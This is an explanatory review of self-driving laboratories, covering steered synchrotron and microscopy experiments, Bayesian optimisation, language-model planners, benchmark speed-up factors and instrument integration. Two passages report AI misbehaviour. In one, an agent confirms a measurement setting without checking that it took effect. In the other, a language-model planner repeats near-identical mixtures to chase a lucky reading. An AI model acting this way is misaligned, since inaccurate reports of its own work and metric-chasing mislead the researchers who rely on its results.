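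In each cycle, motors move the plate until the beam, 0.2 millimetres wide, hits the chosen spot. A detector records the scattered X-rays for 10 seconds. Analysis software reduces the image to three numbers: the size of the ordered patches, how well the rods line up and which way they point. It also estimates the error in each number. A Gaussian process, a probabilistic model, predicts these numbers for every unmeasured spot and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The system next measures the spot where the uncertainty is greatest.

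After a single measurement, the uncertainty at another spot, expressed as a variance, is

σ² = *s*² [1 − ρ² / (1 + *v*/*s*²)]

Here *s*² is the variance before the measurement and *v* is the variance of the measurement's noise. The correlation between the two spots, ρ, falls from 1 towards 0 as they get further apart. A noiseless measurement removes all the variance at its own spot, but only a quarter of the variance at a spot where ρ is 0.5. If *v* equals *s*², half the variance remains at the measured spot, so the software may measure there again.

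The measured values enter the formula only indirectly, because the software uses them to estimate the noise and how quickly the correlation falls with distance. In this mode the points therefore spread out fairly evenly, with extra ones where the data are noisy. After four hours and 464 measurements, Noack and colleagues changed the goal, and for the next 11 hours the software also searched for the spots where the rods lined up best.

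Within the first few hours, the software had found a well-ordered band 10 millimetres wide. A coarse grid would probably have found it too, because 464 points on an ordinary grid would be about 2.5 millimetres apart, and about four rows would cross the band. Noack and colleagues argue that a grid scan with points every 0.2 millimetres could not have found such a region so quickly. That scan would have needed 75,000 measurements, which would take about a month at the pace of this run. Steering is more useful after the region has been found, when the software can concentrate on it.

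Other comparisons had mixed results. *Autonomous Investigations over WS2 and Au{111} with Scanning Probe Microscopy* (2021) used a microscope that scans a surface with a fine tip, and reports that points chosen with a Gaussian process gave better results than comparable grids. Three rules for choosing the points did about equally well. *Active learning-assisted neutron spectroscopy with log-Gaussian processes* (2022) reports that gpCAM did worse than the paper's own method in every test case. However, the comparison used only one of gpCAM's possible scoring rules, and the paper acknowledges that others might give very different results.

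A run can stop when uncertainty falls below a chosen threshold everywhere or when the allotted time runs out. Time can also affect the choice of the next point. *Autonomous microARPES* (2024) describes using gpCAM to map the electrons that light knocks out of a material, with each candidate point's score divided by the time needed to reach and measure it. The software may therefore choose a nearby point over a slightly more informative one on the far side of the sample.

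In the gold-rod experiment, the 1,520 exposures of 10 seconds each took only 4.2 of the 15 hours. Moving the plate, handling the data and choosing points presumably took most of the rest. Without those delays, the same beamtime could have produced about three and a half times as many measurements.

### Changing the plan during a run

Luthra and colleagues used the same beamline with a team of AI agents built on Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. The agents wrote and adjusted the code that connected the parts of the loop, while gpCAM still chose which points to measure and established software analysed the data. One scientist directed the agents in plain English over three sessions totalling more than 50 hours. The main sample was a film of semiconductor nanorods, some lying flat in layers and others standing upright in a hexagonal pattern.

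Setting up took 113, 100 and 133 minutes. After the scientist asked for a change to the experiment, such as a new goal or search area, the altered loop took a median of 22 minutes to make its first measurement. Such changes had previously taken a few hours. The sessions averaged about 17 hours. At that length, cutting the setup from six hours to two would leave 15 hours for measuring instead of 11, or 36% more.

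This was not a controlled comparison. The six-hour figure for earlier experiments is rough, and the new setup times exclude the work of preparing the agents' instructions and reference material. The test also involved one scientist at one beamline, so it is hard to know how a newcomer would do. Still, the saving is probably too large to be just an artefact of how the team counted the time.

### Choosing where to take a spectrum

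Electron microscopy involves a similar choice, because the microscope can image a whole area quickly but takes spectra one spot at a time. Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* that the time required and beam damage rule out dense grids of spectra.

Software by Pratiush and colleagues starts with an image and a few spectra from random spots. It reduces each spectrum to one number, such as the total X-ray count, and trains a model to predict that number from the small patch of image around the spot. It then picks the spot whose predicted response differs most from a reference set of the strongest responses so far. The microscope moves its beam there and records another spectrum, and the cycle repeats until it reaches the measurement limit. This suits a search for rare defects, where nobody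 knows in advance what an interesting response looks like. They compared the method with other strategies on stored data with known answers, then ran it on a real microscope.

In *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, Kalinin (2026) gives the software more choices. It can take another image, choose the image's size and scan speed, or take a spectrum. The experiment was a simulation in which the software had to use units of time to reveal stored measurements of metal nanoparticles. Each run had 150 units, and the initial measurements took about 53 of them. Kalinin ran each of three predictive models 12 times with each of two goals: finding the strongest response and learning to predict the response everywhere.

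The best model depended on the goal. A deep-learning model combined with a Gaussian process was the most accurate when it had all the data and was especially good at finding the strongest response. But within the time limit, a simpler model made of decision trees gave more accurate predictions across the sample.

Letting the software learn how to divide its time had less obvious benefits. Some runs with simple rules, such as alternating between images and spectra, found stronger responses than the trained controller. The controller chose images about 16 pixels wide on average, almost the same as the 16.3-pixel average of the available options, so it may not have learned much about which settings to prefer.

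### How steered experiments go wrong

Samples drift as they warm up or as the stage settles. If a sample moved one nanometre a minute, a beam aimed at the centre of a particle five nanometres wide would miss it after ten minutes. The software would match the spectrum to the wrong part of the image and learn a false relationship. Kalinin simulated drift in a second set of runs and found that the software was much more accurate when it took new images to correct the position. These corrections used time that could have been spent collecting spectra, so the software has to decide how often to make them.

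Beam damage is harder to correct because the sample may never recover. The rule that sends the beam back to noisy spots is sensible if the noise is random, but if damage is causing the noise, each repeat measurement makes it worse. Limiting the dose at each spot would prevent this, but would leave some spots uncertain.

Artefacts can also influence which measurements a loop chooses. Noack and colleagues showed in simulations that a model which ignores noise produces false local features. Their film data showed that ignoring noise would also have changed which points were measured next. In one of Luthra and colleagues' sessions, the analysis reported rod directions for patterns that contained no valid peak, until the scientist noticed. The scientist also saw that the measurements lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid instead of using the intended minimum step of 0.01 millimetres. An agent had confirmed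 the setting without checking that it took effect. The scientist was the first to catch 20%, 9% and 18% of the errors in the three sessions, and the agents caught the rest, including some of the scientist's own mistakes.

A model's confidence is a poor safeguard against these errors. In Kalinin's simulation, a fall in uncertainty after a measurement was only weakly related to whether the predictions had improved. With one of the three models, predictions tended to get worse when confidence rose. Uncertainty may still help choose measurement points over a longer run, but a stopping rule based on it needs an independent check, such as a few measurements kept out of the model's training data.

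Data can also arrive faster than computers can use them. *Autonomous synthesis of metastable materials* (2021) describes an early experiment of this kind at a synchrotron in New York State, where the detector recorded an X-ray pattern every 50 milliseconds. If a model took a minute to update, 1,200 more patterns would arrive. *Autonomous microARPES* reports training times of less than a minute for up to 1,000 points. The training time of a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of points, so 10,000 points could take up to 17 hours. Teams can retrain less often or use approximate models, but the software then makes some decisions with an outdated or less accurate map.

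People still have to mount unusual samples. At NanoTerasu, someone has to stick each sample to a plate with carbon tape and bolt the plate to the holder, keeping the sample's surface in the beam's focus. This is easy with a flat piece of metal mesh, but a working battery with wires attached, or a crystal that reacts with air, may need a custom-made holder. Protein crystallographers have automated much more of their sample handling because their crystals fit standard mounts.

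### More knowledge from the same hours

A laboratory that needs more pipetting can buy another liquid handler, but adding a beamline takes years and building a new synchrotron takes longer. Luthra and colleagues point out that physical experiments often share one instrument and one sample, so extra agents can't speed them up the way they can speed up computing. Automation can make each hour of instrument time more productive by shortening setup, avoiding redundant measurements and reducing idle time.

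There may be a lot of room for automation. Noack and colleagues write that large facilities run at 10 to 20 percent utilisation, although they don't define the term. Synchrotrons normally run day and night during their operating periods, so the figure is unlikely to mean that the beam is off most of the time. Unattended operation at a synchrotron mainly spares people the night shift. It can add more measuring time on an electron microscope that would otherwise be idle after its operator goes home.

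A general-purpose robot might eventually mount the awkward samples, but it could not shorten an exposure or add another shift of beamtime. If AI produced ten times as many ideas that needed a synchrotron, and better steering doubled the number researchers could test per hour, they would still need five times as much beamtime to test them all.

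## Choosing the next experiment and measuring the speed-up

The gold-rod experiment at Brookhaven began by measuring wherever its model was least certain, which is a good way to make an accurate map. Someone looking for the best recipe doesn't need accurate predictions for bad ones, so Bayesian optimisation also favours recipes that seem likely to do well. The time this saves is hard to establish because it depends heavily on how people would otherwise have chosen the experiments.

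### Predicting untested recipes

People begin by defining the search space, which is the list of things the software may vary and the range for each. Xu, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Self-Driving Laboratory Optimizes the Lower Critical Solution Temperature of Thermoresponsive Polymers*, describe a small search space used at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. A polymer called PNIPAM turns cloudy in water at about 32 °C, and dissolved salts lower that temperature. The goal was to lower it to 26 °C with a mixture of sodium chloride and sodium bromide, so the search space had two dimensions, one for each salt's concentration. The search started from the results for 13 mixtures spread across that space.

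The software then fits a Gaussian process, which relies on the assumption that similar recipes give similar results. One common formula for the correlation between two recipes is

ρ = exp(−*d*² / 2ℓ²)

where *d* is the distance between them in the search space and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the similarity fades. Recipes one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and recipes two length scales apart have a correlation of 0.14. The software usually estimates a separate length scale for each ingredient from the data. Xu and colleagues used a related formula and got a shorter length scale for sodium chloride than for sodium bromide, which suggests that the clouding temperature was more sensitive to sodium chloride.

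The synchrotron example showed how one measurement reduces the variance elsewhere. The same measurement also moves the predicted value, or mean, at another recipe to

μ = *m* + ρ(*y* − *m*) / (1 + *v*/*s*²)

Here *m* and *s*² are the prediction and its variance before the measurement, *y* is the measured result and *v* is the variance of the noise. Suppose the model of the detergent enzyme first predicts a rate of 50 for every recipe, with a standard deviation of 10, and a noiseless test of one recipe gives 70. For another recipe that has a correlation of 0.5 with the tested one, the prediction rises to 60 and the standard deviation falls to 8.7. With many measurements, the software does the same calculation with matrices.

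### Scoring the candidates

An acquisition function combines the mean and the uncertainty into one score for each candidate, and the software picks the candidate with the highest score. A popular choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero:

EI = (μ − *b*)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), with *z* = (μ − *b*)/σ

In this formula, *b* is the best result so far, and μ and σ are the candidate's predicted mean and standard deviation. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*. Suppose the best enzyme rate so far is 80 and two recipes remain.

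| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate, μ | 82 | 76 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 2 | 10 |
| *z* | 1 | −0.4 |
| Chance of beating 80, Φ(*z*) | 0.841 | 0.345 |
| φ(*z*) | 0.242 | 0.368 |
| Expected improvement | 2.17 | 2.30 |

Recipe B wins narrowly because, although it will probably turn out worse than the current best, it has a fair chance of being much better. If its standard deviation were 8 instead of 10, its score would drop to 1.58 and the software would test A. So if the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong, the software will choose poor experiments even if the predictions are accurate.

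Another acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, adds a chosen multiple of σ to μ. Recipe B scores higher with a multiple of 1 (86 to A's 84), but recipe A scores higher with a multiple of 0.5 (83 to B's 81). Someone has to choose the multiple, and often no value is obviously right.

Xu and colleagues changed the expected-improvement formula so that it rewarded closeness to 26 °C instead of a high value. The first mixture their software chose turned cloudy at 24.55 °C, the second at 25.76 °C and the third at 26.08 °C. Repeat measurements of the third mixture varied by about 0.24 °C, so it may have been barely closer to 26 °C than the second.

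### Choosing a batch

A plate or a furnace can test many recipes at once, but the software should not simply choose the recipes with the highest scores. Recipes very similar to B would also score well, and testing them all would mostly repeat one experiment.

One remedy is to choose the batch one recipe at a time, using pretend results. The software picks B, enters the predicted 76 as if it were the test result, and updates the model. For a neighbour of B with the same original prediction and a correlation of 0.9 with it, the standard deviation falls from 10 to 4.4 and the expected improvement from 2.30 to 0.42, so the next place goes to recipe A. Once the batch is full, the software discards the pretend results and waits for the real ones. This spreads the batch out, but the last recipe is still chosen with no more real data than the first.

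### Language models as planners

An ordinary Bayesian optimiser learns only from numerical data on the settings people let it vary and the results. If a paper rules out half the search space, the optimiser cannot use that finding unless someone builds it into its model. A language model can use papers, protocols and error messages, and it can write new analysis code halfway through a search. But it may choose a different experiment when given the same data twice, and it does not automatically calculate how uncertain its predictions are.

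*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a colour-matching task like the one at Argonne. A commercial robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water in a well, always to a total of 250 µL, and a plate reader measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. The task was to reproduce the readings from a hidden mixture. Each planner got one run of 48 experiments, lasting about four hours, for each of three targets. A mixture counted as a match if all three readings were within the plate reader's stated accuracy of the target readings.

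The Bayesian optimiser started with 12 random mixtures. The language model, Claude Opus 5, received the past results and could run Python code. Its instructions referred to the ingredients and readings only as *x* and *y*, so it could not use what it had learned about colour.

| Target | Experiments to match, Bayesian | Experiments to match, language model | Lowest error, Bayesian | Lowest error, language model |
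|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.0040 | 0.0081 |
| 3 | no match | 11 | 0.0292 | 0.0100 |

The errors are in units of optical density, a measure of absorbed light. The language model matched every target sooner, although the Bayesian optimiser eventually got closer to target 2. On target 3, the Bayesian optimiser settled on a narrow range of red mixtures and stopped improving.

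Much of the difference may come from how the searches began. The language model started with five well-chosen mixtures, first equal parts of all the liquids and then each liquid alone. It led by 11 experiments on each of the first two targets, and the Bayesian optimiser's longer start accounts for seven of those. A Bayesian optimiser given the same five mixtures might have done better, or it might have had too little data to choose well.

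The task also favoured the language model. Absorbance rises almost in proportion to the amount of dye until the reading saturates, so a straight line or a simple saturating curve describes it well. The language model tried several such formulas and kept those that fitted, while the Gaussian process assumed only that the surface was smooth. The language model might lose this advantage on a problem with no simple formula.

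Once the language model attributed the remaining error to noise, it kept proposing nearly identical mixtures to get a lucky reading. This doesn't explain the early matches on targets 1 and 3, but it makes the lowest errors less meaningful. In a real search, such repeats would waste experiments and exaggerate the quality of the winning recipe.

One run per target is too few to show that language models are better planners in general. The planner's speed hardly matters here, because the language model took 19 seconds to choose a mixture and the Bayesian optimiser took 16, while making and measuring the mixture took about four and a half minutes. The language model cost $20.83 for all three runs, which is cheap if it saves even a few expensive experiments.

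A laboratory can also combine a language model with a statistical method, as the later Brookhaven sessions did by leaving the choice of measurements to gpCAM. This division of labour seems sensible for many searches, since language models are least needed for the statistical calculation.

### Testing hypotheses about yeast

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that tests statements about how yeast works, rather than tuning a recipe. King, who led the work on Adam and Eve, is one of the researchers.

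The system starts from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast genes, traits and metabolism. Pattern-finding software extracted 735 rules, each describing a group of strains with something in common, such as poor tolerance of lithium. A statistical model then linked the rules to existing measurements of amino acids in 4,678 strains, each missing one gene. Each link is a candidate hypothesis, and the model produced 1,933 of them. For example, if strains that tolerate lithium poorly also contain little arginine, then feeding yeast arginine may help it survive lithium.

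A language model designed tests that the available equipment could run. Automated machinery grew yeast with and without the harmful chemical and the supplement, and also with a control supplement that was not expected to have the same effect. A mass spectrometer then measured the contents of the cells.

Brunnsåker and colleagues tested nine hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with stored data. In three cases, the yeast's resistance changed as predicted. Arginine made caffeine more harmful, glutamate made a compound called spermine more harmful, and aminoadipate partly protected the yeast from formic acid. The cells accumulated the supplement as predicted only in the arginine case, so the proposed explanations for the other two effects are probably incomplete.

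Getting three of nine predictions right is a weak result, because a supplement can raise resistance, lower it or have no clear effect, and random guessing would do as well on average if those outcomes were equally common. Nine cases are too few to judge the hypothesis generator, but they give little reason to trust the other 1,900 or so predictions without testing them.

Some wrong predictions were still useful. Lysine was predicted to make yeast more vulnerable to concentrated sugar, but it made yeast less vulnerable. The aminoadipate hypothesis came from a failed test of glutamate and formic acid, after software analysed the data for substances in the cells that correlated with better growth. That finding needs some caution, because aminoadipate and formic acid are both very toxic to yeast. If one has already stopped most of the growth, adding the other reduces growth by less, which can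 look like protection.

Expected improvement is of little use for work like this, because there is no best result to beat. A good experiment would change what biologists believe, which is much harder to express as a formula. Reusing data can matter as much as choosing experiments well. The ninth hypothesis was that proline lowers resistance to formic acid, and an earlier experiment had used proline as its control. A search of the database found no such effect, so the hypothesis was ranked lower without any more laboratory time.

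The language model also made mistakes when Brunnsåker and colleagues tried hypotheses that combined several conditions. It sometimes reversed the direction of an effect or got the relationship between the conditions wrong. An automated laboratory could run the resulting experiment perfectly and still test the wrong hypothesis.

### Acceleration and enhancement factors

For recipe searches, researchers have two standard measures of how much a planner helps. The acceleration factor compares the number of experiments needed to reach the same target:

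AF = *n*(reference) / *n*(tested)

The enhancement factor compares the best results after the same number of experiments, *n*:

EF(*n*) = best result(tested) / best result(reference)

If random choices take 60 experiments to reach an enzyme rate of 90 and an optimiser takes ten, the acceleration factor is 60/10, or 6. If the best of the first ten random recipes had a rate of 75, the enhancement factor after ten experiments is 90/75, or 1.2.

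The acceleration factor and the enhancement factor can give very different impressions of the same machine. Adesiji and colleagues cite an automated search for tough 3D-printed structures that compared Bayesian optimisation with a grid covering the whole search space. The acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the best structure from the grid and 56 when it was the best from the optimiser. The enhancement factor was only about 1.2, so the optimiser saved many experiments but found structures that were only slightly tougher.

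The enhancement factor has a ceiling, which explains some of this. A single random experiment has an even chance of beating the median recipe, so the largest possible enhancement over random sampling is the best result in the search space divided by the median. If the best detergent is only 1.3 times as fast as the median one, no planner can achieve an enhancement factor of 2.

### What a median of six means

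In an August 2025 review, Adesiji and colleagues collected 63 benchmarks from 42 studies of self-driving laboratories. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Enhancement usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per dimension of the search space. With four ingredients to vary, the detergent search would reach that point after 40 to 80 of its planned 144 wells. After the peak, the advantage over random sampling shrinks, because random sampling eventually finds good recipes too.

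The chance that *n* random recipes all miss the top 1% is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below a half at 69 recipes. A planner with the median acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12 recipes to reach the same odds. That is a big saving, but it is relative to random selection, which few chemists use.

The review lists 33 acceleration factors individually. The reference was random sampling in 19, and a grid or another way of spreading points evenly in six. Another six compared one algorithm with another, and only two involved people. The median factor against random sampling alone is 5.

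Most of the benchmarks also involved no new physical experiments. Nineteen of the 33 were retrospective, meaning the planner searched a table of old results or a model fitted to them. Seven used computer simulations, and only seven compared planners in new physical experiments. The factor of 100 came from a simulated search based on data from Ada, the thin-film laboratory. In that search, 100 guided choices did as well as 10,000 random ones.

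Replaying old data requires no new experiments, so a search can be repeated hundreds of times to reduce the effect of luck. But the planner can choose only recipes that someone has already tested, and each recipe returns the same reading every time. Replaying also doesn't test how the planner handles problems such as a blocked tube or a bad batch of reagent.

The median is 5 for the retrospective benchmarks and 18 for the seven physical ones, so replays don't appear to inflate the overall median. The gap doesn't show that optimisers perform better in real laboratories, because three of the seven physical benchmarks come from the work on printed structures, and only about 40% of the papers on self-driving laboratories that the review examined included a benchmark. Teams may be more willing to run a second set of experiments, or to publish it, when the comparison looks good.

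The acceleration factor for Smart Dope, a system for making quantum dots, depends heavily on which experiments are counted. The reported factor of 37.5 is the second highest among the physical benchmarks. Researchers first made 150 samples spread evenly across a search space of nine dimensions. The best had a quantum yield of 151%, meaning that the dots emitted about three photons for every two they absorbed. The optimiser then reached 158% in four more experiments, and dividing 150 by 4 gives 37.5. But the optimiser had learned from the first 150 samples. If they are included, it needed 154 experiments to beat what evenly spread sampling had achieved in 150, so there was no acceleration. The true benefit probably lies between these extremes, because the optimiser might have managed with a smaller starting set, but this comparison doesn't show how much smaller.

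### Comparisons with people

For a working laboratory, the most relevant baseline for measuring speed-up is a competent scientist. In the best-known comparison that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser tried to raise the yield of the same reaction in a ten-dimensional search space, with the result of each experiment looked up from stored data. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher. By the fifteenth, the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions in the data, which none of the chemists found.

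The chemists led early because they already knew something about such reactions, while the optimiser had to learn everything from the results. If each experiment takes a month and the budget covers only six, asking a chemist would be better. A language model trained on the literature might also do well in those early rounds, but the colour test couldn't show this because it hid the subject from the model.

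Another comparison varied only the temperature of a synthesis. People needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature and the optimiser needed ten, an acceleration factor of 1.3. The optimiser was this fast only with suitable settings, which a laboratory might not know in advance. With a single variable, a person can plot the results and see which value to try next, so an optimiser adds little.

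The other human comparison in the list also has a factor of 1.3, but it compares a person with random sampling. In a search for battery electrolytes with three variables, the person needed 1.3 times as many experiments as random sampling, and Bayesian optimisation was six times faster than random sampling. If both factors refer to the same target, the optimiser was about eight times faster than the person. Human judgement is therefore not always better than chance. The evidence doesn't establish 1.3 as the typical advantage over a human, because it covers only a handful of tasks and includes no large physical comparison.

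### From fewer experiments to less time

In the hypothetical cycle used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law, faster handling and design cut the time from 100 hours to 64, a 1.56-fold speed-up. If experiments run one at a time and the planner has an acceleration factor of 6 compared with random choices, the whole search becomes about 9 times faster (1.56 × 6). Compared with a good chemist's choices, the factor might be only 1.3, which would make the search about twice as fast.

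Even these figures assume that the factors can be multiplied together, which is often wrong. The biggest problem is that random experiments can all run at once. Suppose random sampling needs 60 tests and an optimiser needs ten, an acceleration factor of 6. If all 60 random tests fit on one plate, they take a single 100-hour cycle, even without the faster equipment. The optimiser's ten tests, run one after another on the faster equipment, take 640 hours, more than six times as long. Choosing tests in batches would narrow the gap, but the optimiser's main benefit here would be using less material.

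The two improvements can also interfere with each other. Shrinking an experiment to save time often makes its results noisier, as with the protein recipes that GPT-5 chose, and noise makes optimisation harder. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the number of experiments needed grew in proportion to the steepness of the peak in the search space. For the steepest peaks, adding noise drastically increased that number. A laboratory that shortens its cycle this way could therefore lose some of its acceleration factor.

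Setup time also reduces the speed-up. Sixty experiments run in sequence at 100 hours each take 6,000 hours, while ten at 64 hours each take 640. If the automated line first needs 12 weeks of engineering, the total rises to about 2,650 hours and the speed-up falls from 9 to 2.3. With an acceleration factor of 1.3, the speed-up would fall from 2 to 1.2. Later searches on the same line would avoid most of this setup time, provided the new question suited the same equipment.

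### Five weeks instead of 60

Some claims give the time saved instead of these factors. According to *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a self-driving laboratory cut the search for a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics, from an estimated 60 weeks to five. The article cites *Accelerated discovery of CO2-to-C3-hydrocarbon electrocatalysts with human-in-the-loop* (Kim, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025), which describes work done mainly at the University of Toronto. Edward Sargent, one of the leaders of that search, is also an author of *The convergent laboratory*.

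The search covered 15 metals, alone and in combinations of two or three. A robotic platform made 60 catalysts in about 28 hours. A set of ten small reactors tested 30 catalysts at three electrical currents in 2.1 hours, not counting the automated gas analysis afterwards. The team first tested 120 catalysts, covering every metal alone and every pair in equal proportions, and then ran five rounds of 30.

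Chemists stayed involved in choosing the experiments for those rounds. The model predicted whether a catalyst would pass a threshold by adding up a separate curve for each feature, such as the presence of copper or how strongly a molecule sticks to the surface. Chemists could look at each curve and redraw it if it conflicted with what they knew. In the fourth round, the edited model identified all ten high performers, with two false alarms. The fifth round produced the best catalyst, which is 98% copper and 2% indium. By then the edited and unedited models were about equally good, presumably because the data now contained what the chemists had been adding by hand.

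Kim and colleagues put the overall acceleration at about 165 times, the product of a factor of about 33 from the equipment and 5 from the chemists' knowledge. They give 26.7 for the full experimental workflow, including idle time. None of these factors converts five weeks to 60. Multiplying five weeks by 26.7 gives about 134 weeks, and multiplying by 165 gives nearly 16 years. The equipment factors account for human labour as well as throughput, so they are not ratios of calendar time and need not match the 60-week figure.

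Huerta and colleagues do not explain where the 60-week figure comes from. They may have assumed a rate of work. Their dataset contains 300 compositions, which works out to 60 a week over five weeks, or five a week over 60 weeks. Five a week is one each working day, a believable pace for making and testing catalysts by hand, but this explanation is only a guess.

If the estimate came from such a calculation, it assumes that a conventional team would have tested all 300 compositions. Experienced chemists might have focused on copper much sooner, since copper alone was among the better propylene catalysts in the first set of tests, or they might have given up before trying traces of indium. The five weeks may also leave out the time spent building the platform. The ratio of 12 is plausible as a comparison of how fast two laboratories can work through the same list. Showing that the discovery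 itself came 12 times sooner would require a comparison with a real conventional search.

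## Connecting and reconfiguring instruments

In the earlier example of a line built for one search, 12 weeks of engineering reduced the speed-up from ninefold to 2.3-fold. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this integration labour has become the bottleneck, because AI agents can increasingly propose new experiments, but a self-driving laboratory can run only the procedures its builders prepared it for.

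### Why two working instruments do not make a line

A laboratory's liquid handler and plate reader may both work well when a technician carries plates between them and presses the buttons. Replacing the technician requires a way to operate the instruments as well as a robotic arm to move the plates.

A lab's instruments may have no common way to receive instructions. One might accept commands from a program while another has only buttons on a screen. A microscope at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia needed seven programs from different makers, which someone had to launch in a fixed order, according to *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of several such projects by the technology company noze.

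Sample holders also have to fit each instrument. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that a holder may fit straight into an X-ray diffractometer but be useless in a device that tests the same material as part of a battery. Microplates avoid much, but not all, of this trouble because they share a footprint. When Bai and colleagues' system moved a plate from an Opentrons liquid handler to a heat sealer and then to a reader, the arm had to put the plate down halfway and pick it up again by its short side so that it would fit into the reader's slot.

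Loading a plate into a liquid chromatograph, which separates and measures the chemicals in a sample, was harder still because the makers had designed it for people to load. The arm needed 32 separate actions to load one plate, including releasing a spring-loaded lock, pulling a drawer straight out and lowering the plate into a holder with less than a millimetre to spare.

Scheduling can fail even when every machine has time to spare. Suppose each plate needs a five-minute reading when it arrives and another exactly an hour later. If a plate arrives every 15 minutes, the reader is busy for only 10 minutes in every 15, but the first plate is due back when the fifth arrives. Sending a plate every 13 minutes removes the clash, even though it makes the reader busier, because the first plate's second reading now falls between two arrivals. A real schedule also has to allow for the time the arm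 takes to move plates and for machines that run late.

A technician would notice a missing plate, but a script may dispense onto the bare deck. Some of the devices Bai and colleagues used failed without reporting an error, so the software could not distinguish failure from success. If a liquid handler adds the enzyme but its reply is lost, resending the command doubles the dose. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving every command a unique key, so that software can detect a repeat, and a rule for how long to wait and whether to retry.

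Poor records make such faults difficult to trace. If two computers' clocks differ by three minutes, the combined log may show the reader measuring a plate before the dispenser filled it. Zhang and colleagues propose a system that would record the clock differences and link each command to the event that prompted it. Researchers could then distinguish a bad instruction from a good one that a safety check blocked or a device failed to carry out. The team has an initial version of the control software but has not finished testing the system on hardware.

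### From separate machines to a first valid run

After buying its machines, a laboratory has to place them within reach of the robotic arm, teach the arm where each plate goes and calibrate the dispenser before the software work begins. noze describes the software stage of a project at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The researchers wanted to measure dose-response curves, which show how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance.

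The team's line had a liquid handler, a plate reader, an arm and several cameras, spread across three computers. The arm's software checked a folder for files describing the arm's next job. The liquid handler accepted commands only through an old Windows scripting system. The plate reader had no programming interface, so the team presumably wrote software to operate its on-screen controls. Such software could break if an update moved a button.

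The researchers took about eight hours to write the drivers (programs that translate commands for each device) and the coordinating software. They used an AI agent and the Model Hardware Standard, a new specification from Anthropic.

Before the first experiment, the system was tested on six deliberate faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. It blocked the run in all six cases before anything moved. However, all six faults could be detected before the run started, and a clogged tip or a dropped plate would have been a harder test.

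The first run was invalid because the highest concentration, 200 micrograms per millilitre, saturated the measurement and the fitted curve matched the data poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate. This time the fit was good enough for the agent to accept the result, and no one had to intervene.

The eight hours cover the drivers and the coordinating software. Buying, placing and calibrating the machines would take additional time, which noze does not report.

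### When automation pays for itself

Let *F* be the hours of integration, *m* the hours of work in a manual run and *a* the hours that someone has to attend an automated run. Doing *N* runs by hand takes *Nm* hours, and automating them takes *F* + *Na*. The two are equal when

N = F / (m − a)

With illustrative values of 400 hours for *F*, 6 for *m* and 1 for *a*, each automated run saves 5 hours, so recovering the 400 hours takes 80 runs. If *F* falls to 8 hours, as in the software work at Carnegie Mellon, it takes two runs.

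The rule counts only labour, so it leaves out the price of the machines and any benefit from running them at night. It also treats everyone's hours as equal. If an engineer's hour costs twice as much as a technician's, breaking even on labour costs takes 160 runs instead of 80.

If automating a test takes 400 hours and saves five hours per run, a hospital that runs the test four times a day recovers that time after 80 runs, or 20 days. Exploratory research takes much longer because each result may change the protocol. Suppose a project changes its protocol after every ten runs, and each change takes 40 hours of reprogramming and testing. Ten runs save 50 hours, so only 10 hours remain after the next change. The project then needs 360 runs to recover the original 400 hours. If each change took more than 50 hours, the project would never recover them.

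If each protocol change took only four hours, the same project would break even after 87 runs, nearly as soon as one that never changed its protocol. An exploratory laboratory should therefore ask a supplier how long it takes to switch to a second protocol, as well as how long it takes to set up the first.

### Standard interfaces, carts and coordinating software

SiLA 2 (Standardisation in Lab Automation), an open standard available since 2018, provides a common way to describe what instruments can do. As Zhang and colleagues explain, each instrument lists its capabilities as Features, which contain Commands and Properties. An incubator might have a temperature Feature, with a Command to set the temperature and a Property that reports the current one. Each value has a defined type, so the incubator can reject "warm" where a number is required. A program that supports the standard can discover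 the incubator on the network and control it without special code for that model. This works only if the maker or someone else has written the SiLA software for the instrument, and it does not solve physical incompatibilities, such as a plate that does not fit.

Modular carts handle some of the physical work of reconfiguring instruments. Ginkgo Bioworks, which used its carts for the protein experiments with GPT-5, sells them with quick-connect interfaces so that laboratories can add, remove or rearrange carts. The company says they work with more than 30 standard instruments and that reconfiguring a line takes "hours, not months". That claim covers instruments the company has already integrated, and an unusual instrument would still need its own driver and mounting.

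Orchestration software assigns tasks to instruments and schedules them, and equipment makers have sold it for years. An Argonne National Laboratory platform for testing how antibiotics affect bacteria, described on the laboratory's *Growth Curve* page, used the SoftLinx program to coordinate its instruments for two years.

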